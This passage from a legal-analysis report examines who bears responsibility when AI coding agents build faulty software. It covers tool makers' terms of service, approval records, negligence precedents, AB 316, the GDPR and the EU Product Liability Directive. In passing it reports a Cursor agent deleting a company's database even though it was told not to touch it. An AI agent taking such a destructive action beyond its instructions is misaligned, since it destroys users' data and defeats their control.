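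This arrangement can also fail, because a manager may rate everything as low risk or appoint a reviewer who never objects. Somebody outside the department should therefore test the ratings occasionally, and the highest tier needs a reviewer whom the manager doesn't choose.

### The clinic manager and her employer

In the clinic, the candidates collapse into one person, so there was no colleague who might have objected. What remains is to decide how much she should have to explain to the clinic's owners, and how much they should have to explain themselves. (What the clinic owes its patients is a separate matter of law.)

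Wesleyan's form was written for spreadsheets, but it would have flagged the site before release. Private information puts the site at the top of the form's scale for importance, and the code is certainly complex. Asked whether anyone had tested the site beyond the preview, whether a second person could repair it and whether it had technical documentation, she would have had to answer no to nearly everything. The form would not have revealed the open server, because she would probably have said in good faith that patients had to log in. But because of the rating, the site should have gone to somebody who could find the problem.

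She should answer to the owners for publishing patients' records on the day she built the site, without asking anyone to check it. She could have waited, and that decision required no knowledge of programming. She should also answer for not testing whether plans reached the right patients, which she could have done. It would be unfair to discipline her for the missing check on the server, because she could not have seen that it was missing. Punishing her for it would mainly teach the rest of the staff to hide what they build.

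The owners have to answer for the site too. If they had told staff not to put patient data into outside tools and she ignored them, most of the internal blame is hers. If they had no rule, or knew about the site and were pleased to have it so cheaply, they carry the larger share, because they let one employee make every decision about their patients' records and gave her nobody to ask. A one-line rule that nothing holding patient data goes public until an outside expert has looked at it would have been enough to give her a reason to stop, so a small clinic doesn't need an 80-page policy like Wesleyan's.

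## What do the tool makers' contracts say?

The clinic's owners may also want the tool maker to pay for some of the damage, however they divide the blame inside the clinic. Whether they can recover anything depends first on the terms of service, which the manager accepted when she opened her account and probably did not read. Under the best-known tool makers' terms, the clinic would get almost nothing back.

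### Four contracts

Lovable and Replit sell to people who cannot program. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) date from August. Replit's *Commercial Agreement* (2026), dated 26 February, applies to businesses, while consumers have a separate document.

Claude Code and Cursor are better known among professionals. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover people who use Claude Code through an individual plan. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's data. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The clauses described here date from August 2026, and ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists a later version from September.

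| Tool | Who must check the output | Promise about quality | Most the company will pay | Who covers outsiders' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | The user, who is "solely responsible" | None | The last 12 months' fees | The user |
| Replit (business terms) | The customer, according to Replit's documentation | The platform will broadly match its documentation | The last 12 months' fees | Replit for intellectual property claims, the customer for harm to others |
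| Cursor | The user, who bears "all risks" | None | The last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user |
| Claude Code (individual plans) | The user, who should confirm accuracy independently | None | The last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user |

The caps are low because the tools are cheap. Someone who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 under a 12-month cap and $120 under a six-month one. Lovable also excludes lost profits and losses from interrupted business, and Anthropic's terms exclude even direct damages before they set the cap. Replit's consumer terms exclude direct damages too, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation on all categories of damages*.

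The last column of the table concerns *indemnities*, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, usually when an outsider makes a claim against them. If a patient sued the tool maker over the clinic's site and an indemnity applied, the clinic would have to reimburse the tool maker for its legal costs and any damages. The caps protect only the companies, so the contracts set no maximum on what a user might owe under an indemnity.

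Anthropic's indemnity explicitly covers products the user develops with its tools. Lovable's is less clear. It covers claims about "Customer Data you provide", and the terms define Customer Data to include applications the user creates. It might therefore cover claims about a defective application, although a user could argue that Lovable's AI, rather than the user, provided the code.

None of the four companies promises to cover its customers' losses from defects. Replit will defend a business customer if someone claims that the AI's output infringes a copyright or patent, or uses a stolen trade secret. Its limit on liability applies to this promise too, so the promise may be worth only a few hundred dollars to a small customer. Anthropic also covers business customers against intellectual property claims, according to ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*. Businesses presumably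 get this protection partly because they can't inspect the model's training data. The clinic manager can't inspect the code either, but none of the companies offers similar protection against defects in it.

Cursor's terms also have a clause about agents that run code without anyone approving it first. A user who turns this feature on accepts the risk of defects, outages and lost data, and is responsible for arranging safeguards, tests and monitoring. A customer who lost a database as PocketOS did would have a weak claim against Cursor under this clause, even if they had clearly told the agent not to touch it.

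### "Build anything you can dream of"

A table in Replit's documentation divides responsibilities between the company and its users. Replit is responsible for generating the code, running the servers and backing up the databases it manages. Users are responsible for checking that the code is correct and secure, deciding who can see what in the published application, testing the application against attack and complying with the law.

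On the page, Replit says it wants its users to "build anything you can dream of", and that this freedom leaves some decisions to them. It also advises them to read the agent's code, especially the parts that handle logins and data. This is good advice for a programmer, but Replit also sells to designers and support staff, and in its Missions product agents do even the testing.

Lovable advertises that most of its builders describe their roles as non-technical, but its terms make builders solely responsible for "reviewing, validating, and using" the code. The two statements are compatible because a builder can hire a reviewer, even if that costs far more than the subscription.

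Advertising can also promise things that the contract disclaims. In 2025, Lovable claimed that its sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". The company's current terms do not guarantee that the service will be secure, and they replace all earlier "communications, and understandings" between the company and the user. Someone who relied on such an advertisement today would have trouble arguing that it was part of the contract. They might still complain that the advertisement was misleading, since consumer protection law often forbids misleading advertising regardless of the contract's terms.

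### Fourteen documents from nine tools

These terms are typical of the industry. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared fourteen policy documents covering nine tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers independently read each document for what it said about ownership, responsibility, data and automated use. They found that the companies consistently gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, say that users own the output but must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

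The companies differ more over claims by outsiders. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, requires users to cover claims about both what they enter into its AI and what it produces. OpenAI covers some claims about output for enterprise customers, but not if the customer ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

Treude argues that these contracts treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of a tool. That makes sense when a programmer accepts one suggested line of code, but less sense when an agent changes many files with nobody watching. Anthropic's terms do have a separate word, "Actions", for things the AI does on the user's behalf, such as changing software. They warn that Actions may not work as the user intended, but make the user responsible for all of them.

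The study also found that the duty to check output rarely appears in the products themselves. A developer might see it only when opening an account, in a long document written for lawyers. This omission could matter more for non-programmers, who may not know that code needs reviewing unless they read it in the product.

The study shows what companies wrote, which may differ from what a court would enforce. Its sample is also uneven. For Amazon's tool, it includes only a 2023 service level agreement, and such agreements usually cover how reliably a service stays online.

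### What an approval record proves

If a contract tells users to check the software, there should be a way to find out later whether they did. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) looked for one in 121 documents, 107 of them distinct. The collection consisted of the documentation for four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), descriptions of the controls that apply to the agents' code, and 18 contracts and policies from seven companies.

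They then followed a change to the software through nine events:

1. Someone assigns the task.
2. The agent produces a plan, which someone may have to approve.
3. The agent writes the change.
4. It opens a *pull request*, a formal proposal to add the change to the project.
5. Automated checks run.
6. Someone reviews the change.
7. Someone approves it.
8. The project *merges* the change, which means adding it to the main code.
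9. The new version goes into use.

For these events, Farrag and Saber noted who was allowed to act, who did act, who had to check the work, who bore the consequences and what record remained. The platforms log many of the events, but none of the documents describes a record showing that the user did the checking the contract requires. For instance, GitHub's audit log shows that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change or objected to it.

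An approval therefore proves only that something authorized to approve the change did so. It can't show whether anyone understood the code, as Romanchuk and Bondar also argue. This was true before coding agents. Bacchelli and Bird, whom Farrag and Saber cite, sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14% concerned defects.

Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, but its documentation describes a feature that can evaluate and approve changes without a person. The user sets the criteria once, including how much risk is acceptable. For each new pull request, the feature estimates the risk and approves the change if the risk is below the user's threshold. It does not approve the change if another of Cursor's automated reviewers has found something that needs human attention, and it has special rules for changes to the approval policy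 itself. Farrag and Saber found no general requirement in 32 pages of Cursor's documentation for a person to approve an agent's work before it is merged.

People can remain responsible for a job after they delegate it, whether to an employee or to software. But the record looks the same whether a person or the software made the judgement. If an approved change leaks customer data, and the user and Cursor disagree about whether the user evaluated the change, the approval can't settle the disagreement.

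GitHub's cloud agent, by contrast, cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, so a person has to do it. That person may approve a pull request without reading it, but can at least answer questions about the approval. Farrag and Saber note that after they collected their documents, a second company described an arrangement like Cursor's.

GitHub's terms for individual users explicitly require them to review, test and validate the AI's output. The researchers found no such duty in the three documents for large customers that they searched. The explicit duty therefore falls on the users least likely to have a colleague who could do the checking. Large customers may still have to check the output under general law.

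The study covers what companies publish, so it can't show what developers do or whether any firm keeps better records of its own. Gaps in documentation are also hard to prove. Other readers tested eight of the study's claims that something was undocumented and refuted five. The researchers corrected these, but the errors suggest some caution about the main finding, which is also a claim that something is missing.

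A record of the check itself would be more useful than a log showing only that the clinic manager pressed the publish button. In a few minutes, she could have written down that she logged in as an invented patient, asked for another patient's record and got a refusal, with the date and the version of the site. The note would show what she had tested, though not that the site was secure.

### What a contract cannot do

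A contract divides losses between the parties who agreed to it and generally cannot remove anyone else's rights. The clinic's patients never accepted the tool maker's terms, so the cap does not limit what they can claim.

If a patient wins $50,000 from the clinic, the clinic can ask the tool maker to contribute, but the contract caps the tool maker's liability, perhaps at $240. If the law also makes the tool maker liable to the patient, she can sue it instead. The tool maker then has to pay her the $50,000 and can try to recover it from the clinic under the indemnity. In both cases the contract pushes nearly the whole loss onto the clinic, but the patient is better off being able to sue both, because the clinic might have no insurance and go bankrupt. The indemnity would then be worth little, and the tool maker would be left with the loss.

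Courts do not enforce every term, even between the parties to the contract. The contracts allow for this with phrases such as "to the fullest extent permitted by law". Lovable's terms make an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, at least where the company has lost a customer's data. Anthropic and Cursor acknowledge that some places do not let a seller exclude the basic promises about quality that the law adds to a contract.

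Consumer law sets the firmest limits on these contracts. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a business's liability when its conduct kills or injures a consumer. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents traders from excluding or limiting liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Separate EU rules prevent companies from using a contract to avoid product liability to an injured person.

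But these rules define a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession or, in the UK, mainly outside it. A parent who builds a fixture list for a children's football team would normally qualify, but a physiotherapy clinic would not. Many non-programmers who build software probably wouldn't qualify either, since most of the Lovable users surveyed hoped to make money from their applications. Replit's consumer terms similarly allow only personal, non-commercial use, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, so its business terms would apply to a clinic.

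Lovable's terms specify the law and courts of Delaware, and Cursor's specify those of Texas. A business outside the United States might therefore have to argue that its own country's legal protections apply before it could rely on them.

### The clinic under Lovable's terms

If the clinic manager had used Lovable, it might be unclear whether she or the clinic was the customer. Someone who accepts Lovable's terms for an organisation confirms that they have the authority to do so. If the owners had never given her that authority, Lovable could argue that she had made the contract on her own behalf and owed the indemnity personally. Staff who sign up for these tools without asking take the same risk.

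Lovable's terms forbid customers from uploading health information covered by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, and other sensitive categories of data, unless their plan or a separate agreement allows it. Customers who upload such data anyway do so at their own risk and must cover claims against Lovable that arise from it. On an ordinary plan, the clinic would probably have broken this rule when the first real patient's record went onto the site.

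The manager may well not have known about the rule. As a clause in the terms, it does more to protect Lovable from the clinic's claim than to prevent the leak. Lovable would have protected her patients better if its agent had asked whether the site would hold medical records and, if so, stopped to explain what that required.

The injured patient's exercise plan is a different case, because the manager asked for the right thing and the agent got it wrong. Lovable's terms exclude liability for errors in the AI's output regardless of who caused them. They also tell users not to rely on that output for medical purposes "without appropriate safeguards". Lovable could fairly point out that the manager had skipped a simple safeguard, testing whether plans reached the right patients.

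Replit would have given her slightly better guidance. On its page, Replit tells users to explain to the agent who should have access to each part of the application, which she could have done. But it also leaves access control in the published application entirely to the user, saying that it depends on "context only you have". This is only partly right, because although only the clinic knows who should be allowed to read a record, making the server enforce that rule is a programming job, and Replit's agent writes the program.

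Even if the clinic persuaded a court that Lovable was at fault, under the cap it could recover no more than the fees it had paid in the 12 months before the claim. If the clinic paid monthly and made its claim within the first month, that limit would be one month's subscription.

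## Does lack of skill excuse the builder in law?

Under the tool maker's contract, the clinic bears nearly all of any loss, but the contract does not determine whether the clinic owes its patients anything. The clinic's most natural excuse is that its manager cannot program and could not have noticed that the server was open. Courts have heard such excuses for almost two hundred years, from people who stacked hay, drove cars or repaired doors badly, and have usually rejected them.

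### The supposed legal void

Some writers think AI-written code is too new for existing law. Wang (2026), a graduate student in foreign service, argues this in the Oxford Political Review essay *The Responsibility Vacuum: How Vibe Coding Breaks Legal Accountability*. Wang imagines a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. An AI wrote the braking code and nobody read it. The engineers say they didn't write the code, the AI company says it only supplied a tool, and the manufacturer says it doesn't understand the software. Wang calls this a "legal void".

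The argument is that several areas of law assume some human understands the code. If nobody does, there is nobody to hold responsible, and the victim can't prove what went wrong.

The first half of this is mistaken. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires, and people decided to put unread braking code on the road. Saying that they never understood the code is closer to an admission than a defence. Wang partly concedes this when discussing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, accepting that the law can hold developers liable for flaws nobody understood, but objecting that they lack the capacity to prevent the harm. That objection assumes developers are liable, which is nearly the opposite of a void.

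The second half, about proof, is more serious, but someone who had no part in writing code can often work out later what it does. Deng and colleagues traced 1,186 vulnerabilities to probable causes without interviewing any builders. The clinic's site is ordinary code that an expert can read. Proof may be much harder when an AI model makes the decisions while the product is running, as it might in the car. Having human programmers doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. Wang's own example of a scandal, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, predates coding agents by decades. Its faulty data led to more than 900 wrongful convictions of people who ran post offices.

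In March 2026, Wang wrote that no court had yet faced a case about harm from vibe-coded software. The rules below therefore come from older cases, and a court would have to apply them to coding agents by analogy.

### What an injured person has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence has to establish four things. FindLaw lists the same four for claims against suppliers of computer hardware and software.

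1. *Duty*: the defendant had to take care not to harm people in the claimant's position. A clinic plainly owes this to its patients.
2. *Breach*: the defendant took less care than the law requires.
3. *Causation*: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between them is close enough.
4. *Damage*: the claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates, such as a physical injury.

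Lack of skill matters mainly to breach. In the United States, a common starting point is the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law by judges, academics and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the third edition's test: whether someone exercised reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

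In 1947 the judge Learned Hand had expressed a similar comparison as an inequality. If a precaution costs *B* and would reduce the probability of a loss *L* by *P*, then leaving it out is careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*

For the clinic, *B* might be the $1,650 or so that an expert's review would cost. If a leak would do $50,000 of damage, the review is worth its price if it cuts the probability of a leak by more than 3.3 percentage points (1,650 ÷ 50,000). Courts seldom have such figures, and nobody knows how often strangers find a flaw like the clinic's. But the price of the tool isn't part of the calculation, so a cheap subscription does not justify spending less on precautions.

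### A haystack, a learner driver and two doors

The builder's personal ability is not part of the sum either. The classic authority for leaving it out is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1837. Menlove had built a haystack close to his neighbour's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it catches fire, and people warned him about this repeatedly over five weeks, but he said he "would chance it". The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down.

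Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, since he could not help lacking "the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal replied that such a standard would vary as much as the length of people's feet. He held that Menlove had to be as cautious as a person of ordinary prudence.

Menlove had been warned of the danger, though, so he was not simply ignorant. A builder who sees Lovable's list of unresolved critical findings and chooses "Publish anyway" is in much the same position. If the tool gives no warning, the builder has a better defence than Menlove had, but it may still fail.

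The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the usual justification in 1881, in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. He observed that a clumsy person's slips trouble the neighbours as much as deliberate neglect does. He made an exception for obvious incapacities such as blindness, which raises the question of whether an inability to read code could also qualify.

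Two Pennsylvania cases in the same collection suggest how much that would help a builder. In *Smith v. Sneller* (1942), a nearly blind salesman without a cane fell into a trench in the pavement. He lost because he should have used a cane, a dog or a companion to compensate for his poor sight. In *Davis v. Feinstein*, a blind man was sweeping and tapping with his cane when he fell into an open cellar, and the court refused to infer from the fall that he had been careless. The comparison is loose, because both men were suing over their own injuries and programming is a skill rather than a sense. Still, it is sensible to distinguish people who use the available aids from those who don't. The clinic manager isn't expected to spot an open server herself, but she could be expected to use a security scan or a reviewer.

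Being a beginner does not lower the standard of care. Lavinia Weston was learning to drive when she lost control of the car and injured the friend who was teaching her. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal judged her by the same standard as a qualified driver, even though her instructor knew how inexperienced she was.

Australian law once applied a softer rule, under which a learner driver owed less care to the person supervising the lesson. The High Court of Australia abandoned it in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Chief Justice Gleeson noted that four judges in the courts below had tried to work out how much of the accident was due to inexperience and came to four different results. He also noted that a person can be liable for all the harm their negligence causes, however slight the moral fault. The injured passenger's damages came to more than A$9.5 million.

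In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), the Court of Appeal found for an amateur but still held him to an objective standard of skill. Mr Cooper had fitted a handle to his own back door. It came off when a visiting tradesman pulled the door hard to shut it, and the tradesman fell. An expert said the screws should have been longer. The court asked what a reasonably skilled amateur carpenter would have done, regardless of Cooper's personal competence, and found that he had done that. Holding him to what a paying customer could demand of a professional would have been too strict.

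An Irish farmer, by contrast, was held liable for a door he had repaired. Patrick Cogan replaced a broken glass panel in his farmhouse door with ordinary window glass. Years later it shattered, and a visitor lost the sight of an eye. The Advertiser's *D.I.Y Enthusiasts –Beware!* reports that the High Court excused him as a "reasonably competent amateur glazier". In 2017 the Court of Appeal reversed this, finding no evidence that he was one. According to Irish Legal News' *Court of Appeal*, it required the skill of a reasonably competent tradesman, and the undisputed evidence was that no such tradesman would have used anything except safety glass. The visitor was entitled to €200,000 in damages, according to The Irish Times' *Woman who lost eye in 2007 entitled to €200,000 damages*.

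Even then, the Irish court required the farmer to have only enough skill to do that job safely, not a professional glazier's knowledge of the latest building regulations. The trade magazine Building draws the same rule from *James v Butler* (2005), an English case about a man helping to put up a neighbour's conservatory: the standard depends on the type of activity, not the category of person doing it.

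### When attempting the job is the mistake

If the standard of care depends on the task, an unskilled person can be negligent just by taking the task on, before making any particular error. In *Wells v Cooper* the court accepted that some work needs such specialised skill, and is so dangerous if done badly, that a householder is careless to do it at all instead of hiring an expert, but fitting a door handle was not work of that kind. Under section 299 of the second *Restatement*, an act may similarly be negligent if the person lacks the competence that a reasonable person in their position would recognise as necessary. Gleeson stated nearly the same rule in *Imbree*, although nobody there claimed that the learner should not have driven at all.

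The New Zealand Court of Appeal (1958) said that an occupier without technical skill had to get good technical advice and follow it. The jury then had to decide whether the occupier had chosen the contractor, supervised the work and inspected the result with the care expected of a layperson.

It is much fairer to ask the clinic manager this than to ask why she missed the open server, since she knew the site would hold medical records. A parent who builds a fixture list for a children's football team is closer to Mr Cooper, because a mistake in the list would do little harm, such as sending someone to the wrong pitch.

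Most applications fall somewhere between the two, and it is unclear what a "reasonably skilled amateur" does when building software. The amateur carpenter the court had in mind in 1958 had learned by doing the work himself, but a person who has made twenty applications by prompt may have learned very little about servers. It would also not be enough for a builder to show that most others publish without a review. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), US tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried one, but Judge Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

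The builder's best reply is that she did hire an expert, the agent. People who choose a competent contractor to build their house are generally not liable for mistakes a layperson could not have noticed, and today's agents write better code than many professional programmers. Lovable's 2025 promise of near-guaranteed security encouraged such trust.

This reply deserves more sympathy than it would probably get. A human contractor can be sued but an agent cannot, and a court could reasonably say that the manager relied on a tool whose supplier had told her in its terms not to rely on it. The argument would be stronger if the product had run a proper security check and reported that the site was safe for patients' records. A clean report from a separate AI auditor should also count in a builder's favour, since a careful layperson might use such an auditor.

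### Why programmers are rarely sued for malpractice

*Malpractice* is negligence judged by the standard of a profession. A surgeon, for example, has to show the skill of a competent surgeon. Tobey (2018) finds that US courts have "almost universally rejected" malpractice for software, so even professional programmers are generally not held to a professional standard.

Courthouse News reports that a law firm, Ferris & Salter, sued FindLaw, a company that provides services to lawyers, for professional negligence, alleging that FindLaw's technical error had left 730 emails undelivered between 2008 and 2010. A federal judge found that Minnesota law does not recognize such a claim against computer consultants, though no Minnesota court seemed to have addressed the question directly.

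Part of the reason is that anyone may call themselves a programmer without a licence. Doctors, architects and many engineers need one, and it shows who belongs to the profession and what the profession expects. *Who pays the price of computer software failure?*, a law-review note, argues for licensing software engineers and holding them to a professional standard, partly so that the public can tell who is properly trained. In a Cambridge lecture, *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) quotes a voluntary code from BCS, the British computing society, that forbids members to claim competence they don't have. Khachaturov concludes that anyone who uses AI to write code they do not understand is failing in that duty. But the clinic manager is not a member, and a licence for engineers would affect her only if the law also stopped unlicensed people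 from publishing certain kinds of software, much as it stops them from performing surgery.

The other obstacle is the *economic loss rule*, which generally prevents one party to a contract from suing the other in negligence for purely financial losses. Longabaugh (2006), in *Applying Tort Theory to Information Technology*, quotes a definition of these losses that covers a product's inadequate value, the cost of repairing or replacing it, and lost profits, where nobody has been hurt and no other property damaged. Most software failures cause only this kind of loss. A customer whose ordering system breaks usually has to rely on the contract, which usually limits what the supplier will pay.

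None of this protects a programmer whose software physically injures someone, because ordinary negligence still applies. Under section 12 of the third *Restatement*, courts consider above-average skill or knowledge when deciding what was reasonable, which can raise the standard a person must meet, but below-average skill does not lower it.

Non-programmers are therefore held to roughly the same basic standard as programmers for the same task, though professionals sometimes have to do more. In practice the non-programmer may still fare worse, because a professional can produce tests and review records as evidence of care, while the clinic manager has only an afternoon's chat with an agent. A professional who published unread code, however, has to explain why they didn't read it when they could have.

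### Blaming the AI in California

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, compares this defense to a negligent dog owner blaming the dog.

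Nobody seems to have won with this defence anyway. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no successful example and cited one failure, from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

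The Californian law leaves a good deal open. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the state's Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier version might exclude any evidence about what an AI did. The final text says that a defendant may still raise other defences, including evidence on three subjects:

- *Causation*: the records would have leaked anyway, for instance because a member of staff had shared the password.
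- *Foreseeability*: a reasonable person would not have expected this kind of harm.
- *Comparative fault*: some other person or company was partly to blame.

The last is the most useful to a builder, because it lets the clinic blame the tool maker, though not the agent. If a car-rental firm sued PocketOS in California over its lost bookings, PocketOS could not argue that the agent had deleted them by itself, but it could argue that Railway had made it too easy to create access tokens with excessive powers. It is getting harder to argue that a vulnerability in AI-built software was unforeseeable, since an audit has found vulnerabilities in nine applications out of ten.

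The claimant still has to prove all four elements, as the committee and the bill's supporters explicitly said. The law also does not impose *strict liability*, which would make the builder liable without proof of fault.

### The employer's share

The clinic manager built the site as part of her job, and under *vicarious liability* employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Patients will usually sue the clinic rather than the manager, because the clinic is more likely to have insurance. She remains personally liable, and English law in principle allows an employer to reclaim the money from a careless employee, though few employers try.

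A rule against using coding agents would probably not protect the clinic from liability. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus against written orders, and his employer was still liable because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. The outcome was different when an employee pursued a private aim. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, was not vicariously liable for an auditor with a grudge who published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. The clinic's manager had no grudge and wanted patients to be able to book appointments, so her case is probably closer to the bus driver's.

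Firms whose staff have made thousands of applications without telling anyone may be liable for software they do not know they have.

### Whoever holds the data has to protect it

Negligence law is a poor fit for claims about leaked records, because often nobody has been physically hurt. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued an electronics retailer after hackers attacked its systems. The High Court in London struck out the negligence claim, partly because negligence law does not compensate distress alone, and left the customer with a claim under data protection law. US courts differ. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a medical centre, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim for their financial losses.

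Data protection law avoids much of this difficulty. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK largely kept after leaving the EU, the main duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the clinic. It makes no difference who wrote the code. Three articles matter most:

- *Article 24* requires the controller to take appropriate measures to comply with the regulation, and to be able to demonstrate that it complies.
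- *Article 32* requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the available technology and its cost. Where appropriate, this includes regular testing. The article also applies to a *processor*, a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, as a hosting platform normally does.
- *Article 82* gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including distress. The controller escapes only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

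Article 82 of the GDPR reverses part of the burden of proof. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had published millions of people's data from the Bulgarian tax agency. It held that a leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, and that fear of misuse could count as damage. The next year, in a case against the German legal publisher juris, the court held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by blaming someone who acted under its authority. A mistake by an AI agent is therefore unlikely to excuse the controller either.

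The United States has no equivalent general law. Regulators and courts tend to ask whether an organisation had "reasonable security", and the law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *Vibe coding, Real liability*, advises businesses that it hardly matters whether an employee, a contractor or an AI wrote the application. The firm sells such advice, but past enforcement supports it. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to treat weak security at the Wyndham hotel group as an unfair business practice, after hackers had broken in three times. Health providers that bill insurers electronically also have to follow HIPAA's security rules. The government can penalise violations, but patients can't sue under HIPAA and have to rely on state law.

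### The leaked records

If the clinic is in the EU or the UK, it would very probably be liable for the leak. Medical records are among the most sensitive data it could hold, and it put them on a public site the day the site was built, without a security test. It would have to prove that this was appropriate, and it has no evidence that it was. Saying that the manager could not read the code would make things worse, because the clinic would then have to explain why nobody else read it.

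Disputing causation would not help the clinic much, because a competent reviewer or a separate AI auditor would probably have found the open server. Each patient would still have to show some damage, and compensation for distress is often modest, but claims from many patients could add up. The regulator could also impose a fine. The maximum for a breach of Article 32 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though a small clinic should expect far less.

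In the United States the result is less certain. A patient who lost money to identity theft would have a reasonable claim in a state that follows Pennsylvania's approach, but a patient who was only upset might not. Federal health regulators could act in either case if HIPAA covers the clinic. McDonald Hopkins also warns that weak security around AI-built applications can become an issue when a business makes an insurance claim, so the clinic might have trouble with its insurer.

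Unlike her employer, the manager is not the controller, because she ran the site for the clinic and not for her own purposes. Patients would therefore have no claim against her under Article 82. If she had owned the clinic and run it in her own name, she would have been the controller, and her ignorance of servers would not have excused her, just as ignorance of hay would not have excused Menlove.

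## Who must compensate an injured person when no fault is proved?

The patient who followed somebody else's exercise plan could sue the clinic for negligence, but she would have to show that the clinic was careless. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that a defective product injured her. Manufacturers of physical goods in the EU have been strictly liable for such injuries since the 1980s. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, explicitly extends this rule to software.

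The Directive covers products first supplied on the EU market, or first used there in business, after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. A site published in November 2026 could still come under the new rules later, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the clinic manager can have the agent rebuild half the site in an evening.

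### Which countries have passed it into law

A directive requires EU member states to change their own laws, so the patient would sue under her country's version. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states look likely to miss it. The law firm Reed Smith's August survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished the changes and twelve other states as having drafts. It lists no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

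Germany has since finished too, bringing the total to at least four states. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament on 4 December.

If the patient's country is late in implementing the directive, general EU law does not let her use it to sue a private business. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may have a claim against the state for the delay, but both routes are harder than suing under a national law that implements the directive.

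### Which harms count

Only individuals can claim, and Article 6 limits them to certain kinds of harm. The examples here are invented, apart from PocketOS.

| Harm | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | The patient hurts her back doing the wrong exercises |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | A faulty health application causes a depressive illness |
| Distress below that level | No | A patient worries about who has read her records |
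| Damage to property, unless used only for work | Yes | A heating application floods a flat |
| Destruction of purely private data | Yes | A photo application deletes a family's pictures |
| Destruction of data used for work | No | An agent deletes bookings, as at PocketOS |
| Leaked data | No | Strangers read the clinic's records |
| Purely financial loss | No | A shop loses orders while its site is down |

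Compensation covers property used partly for work, but not data used partly for work. If an application ruins a freelancer's laptop, the freelancer can claim for the laptop but not for a file used for both work and family. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

The clinic's two defects therefore lead to different kinds of claim. The misdirected exercise plan caused a physical injury, which the Directive covers. The open server leaked records, and under the Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), data protection law covers leaks instead. A leak that made a patient clinically ill would be a harder case, because the Directive also covers psychological illness, and a product's vulnerability to attack can make it defective.

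Most of the damage in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 would fall outside the Directive too, because it consisted of exposed personal data or deleted business data. Strict liability will probably matter most for a kind of accident that AI-built software has rarely caused so far, or that nobody has publicised.

### What the patient has to prove

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is narrower than what people usually mean by defective software. A booking page that shows the wrong opening hours, for example, is probably not defective under the Directive.

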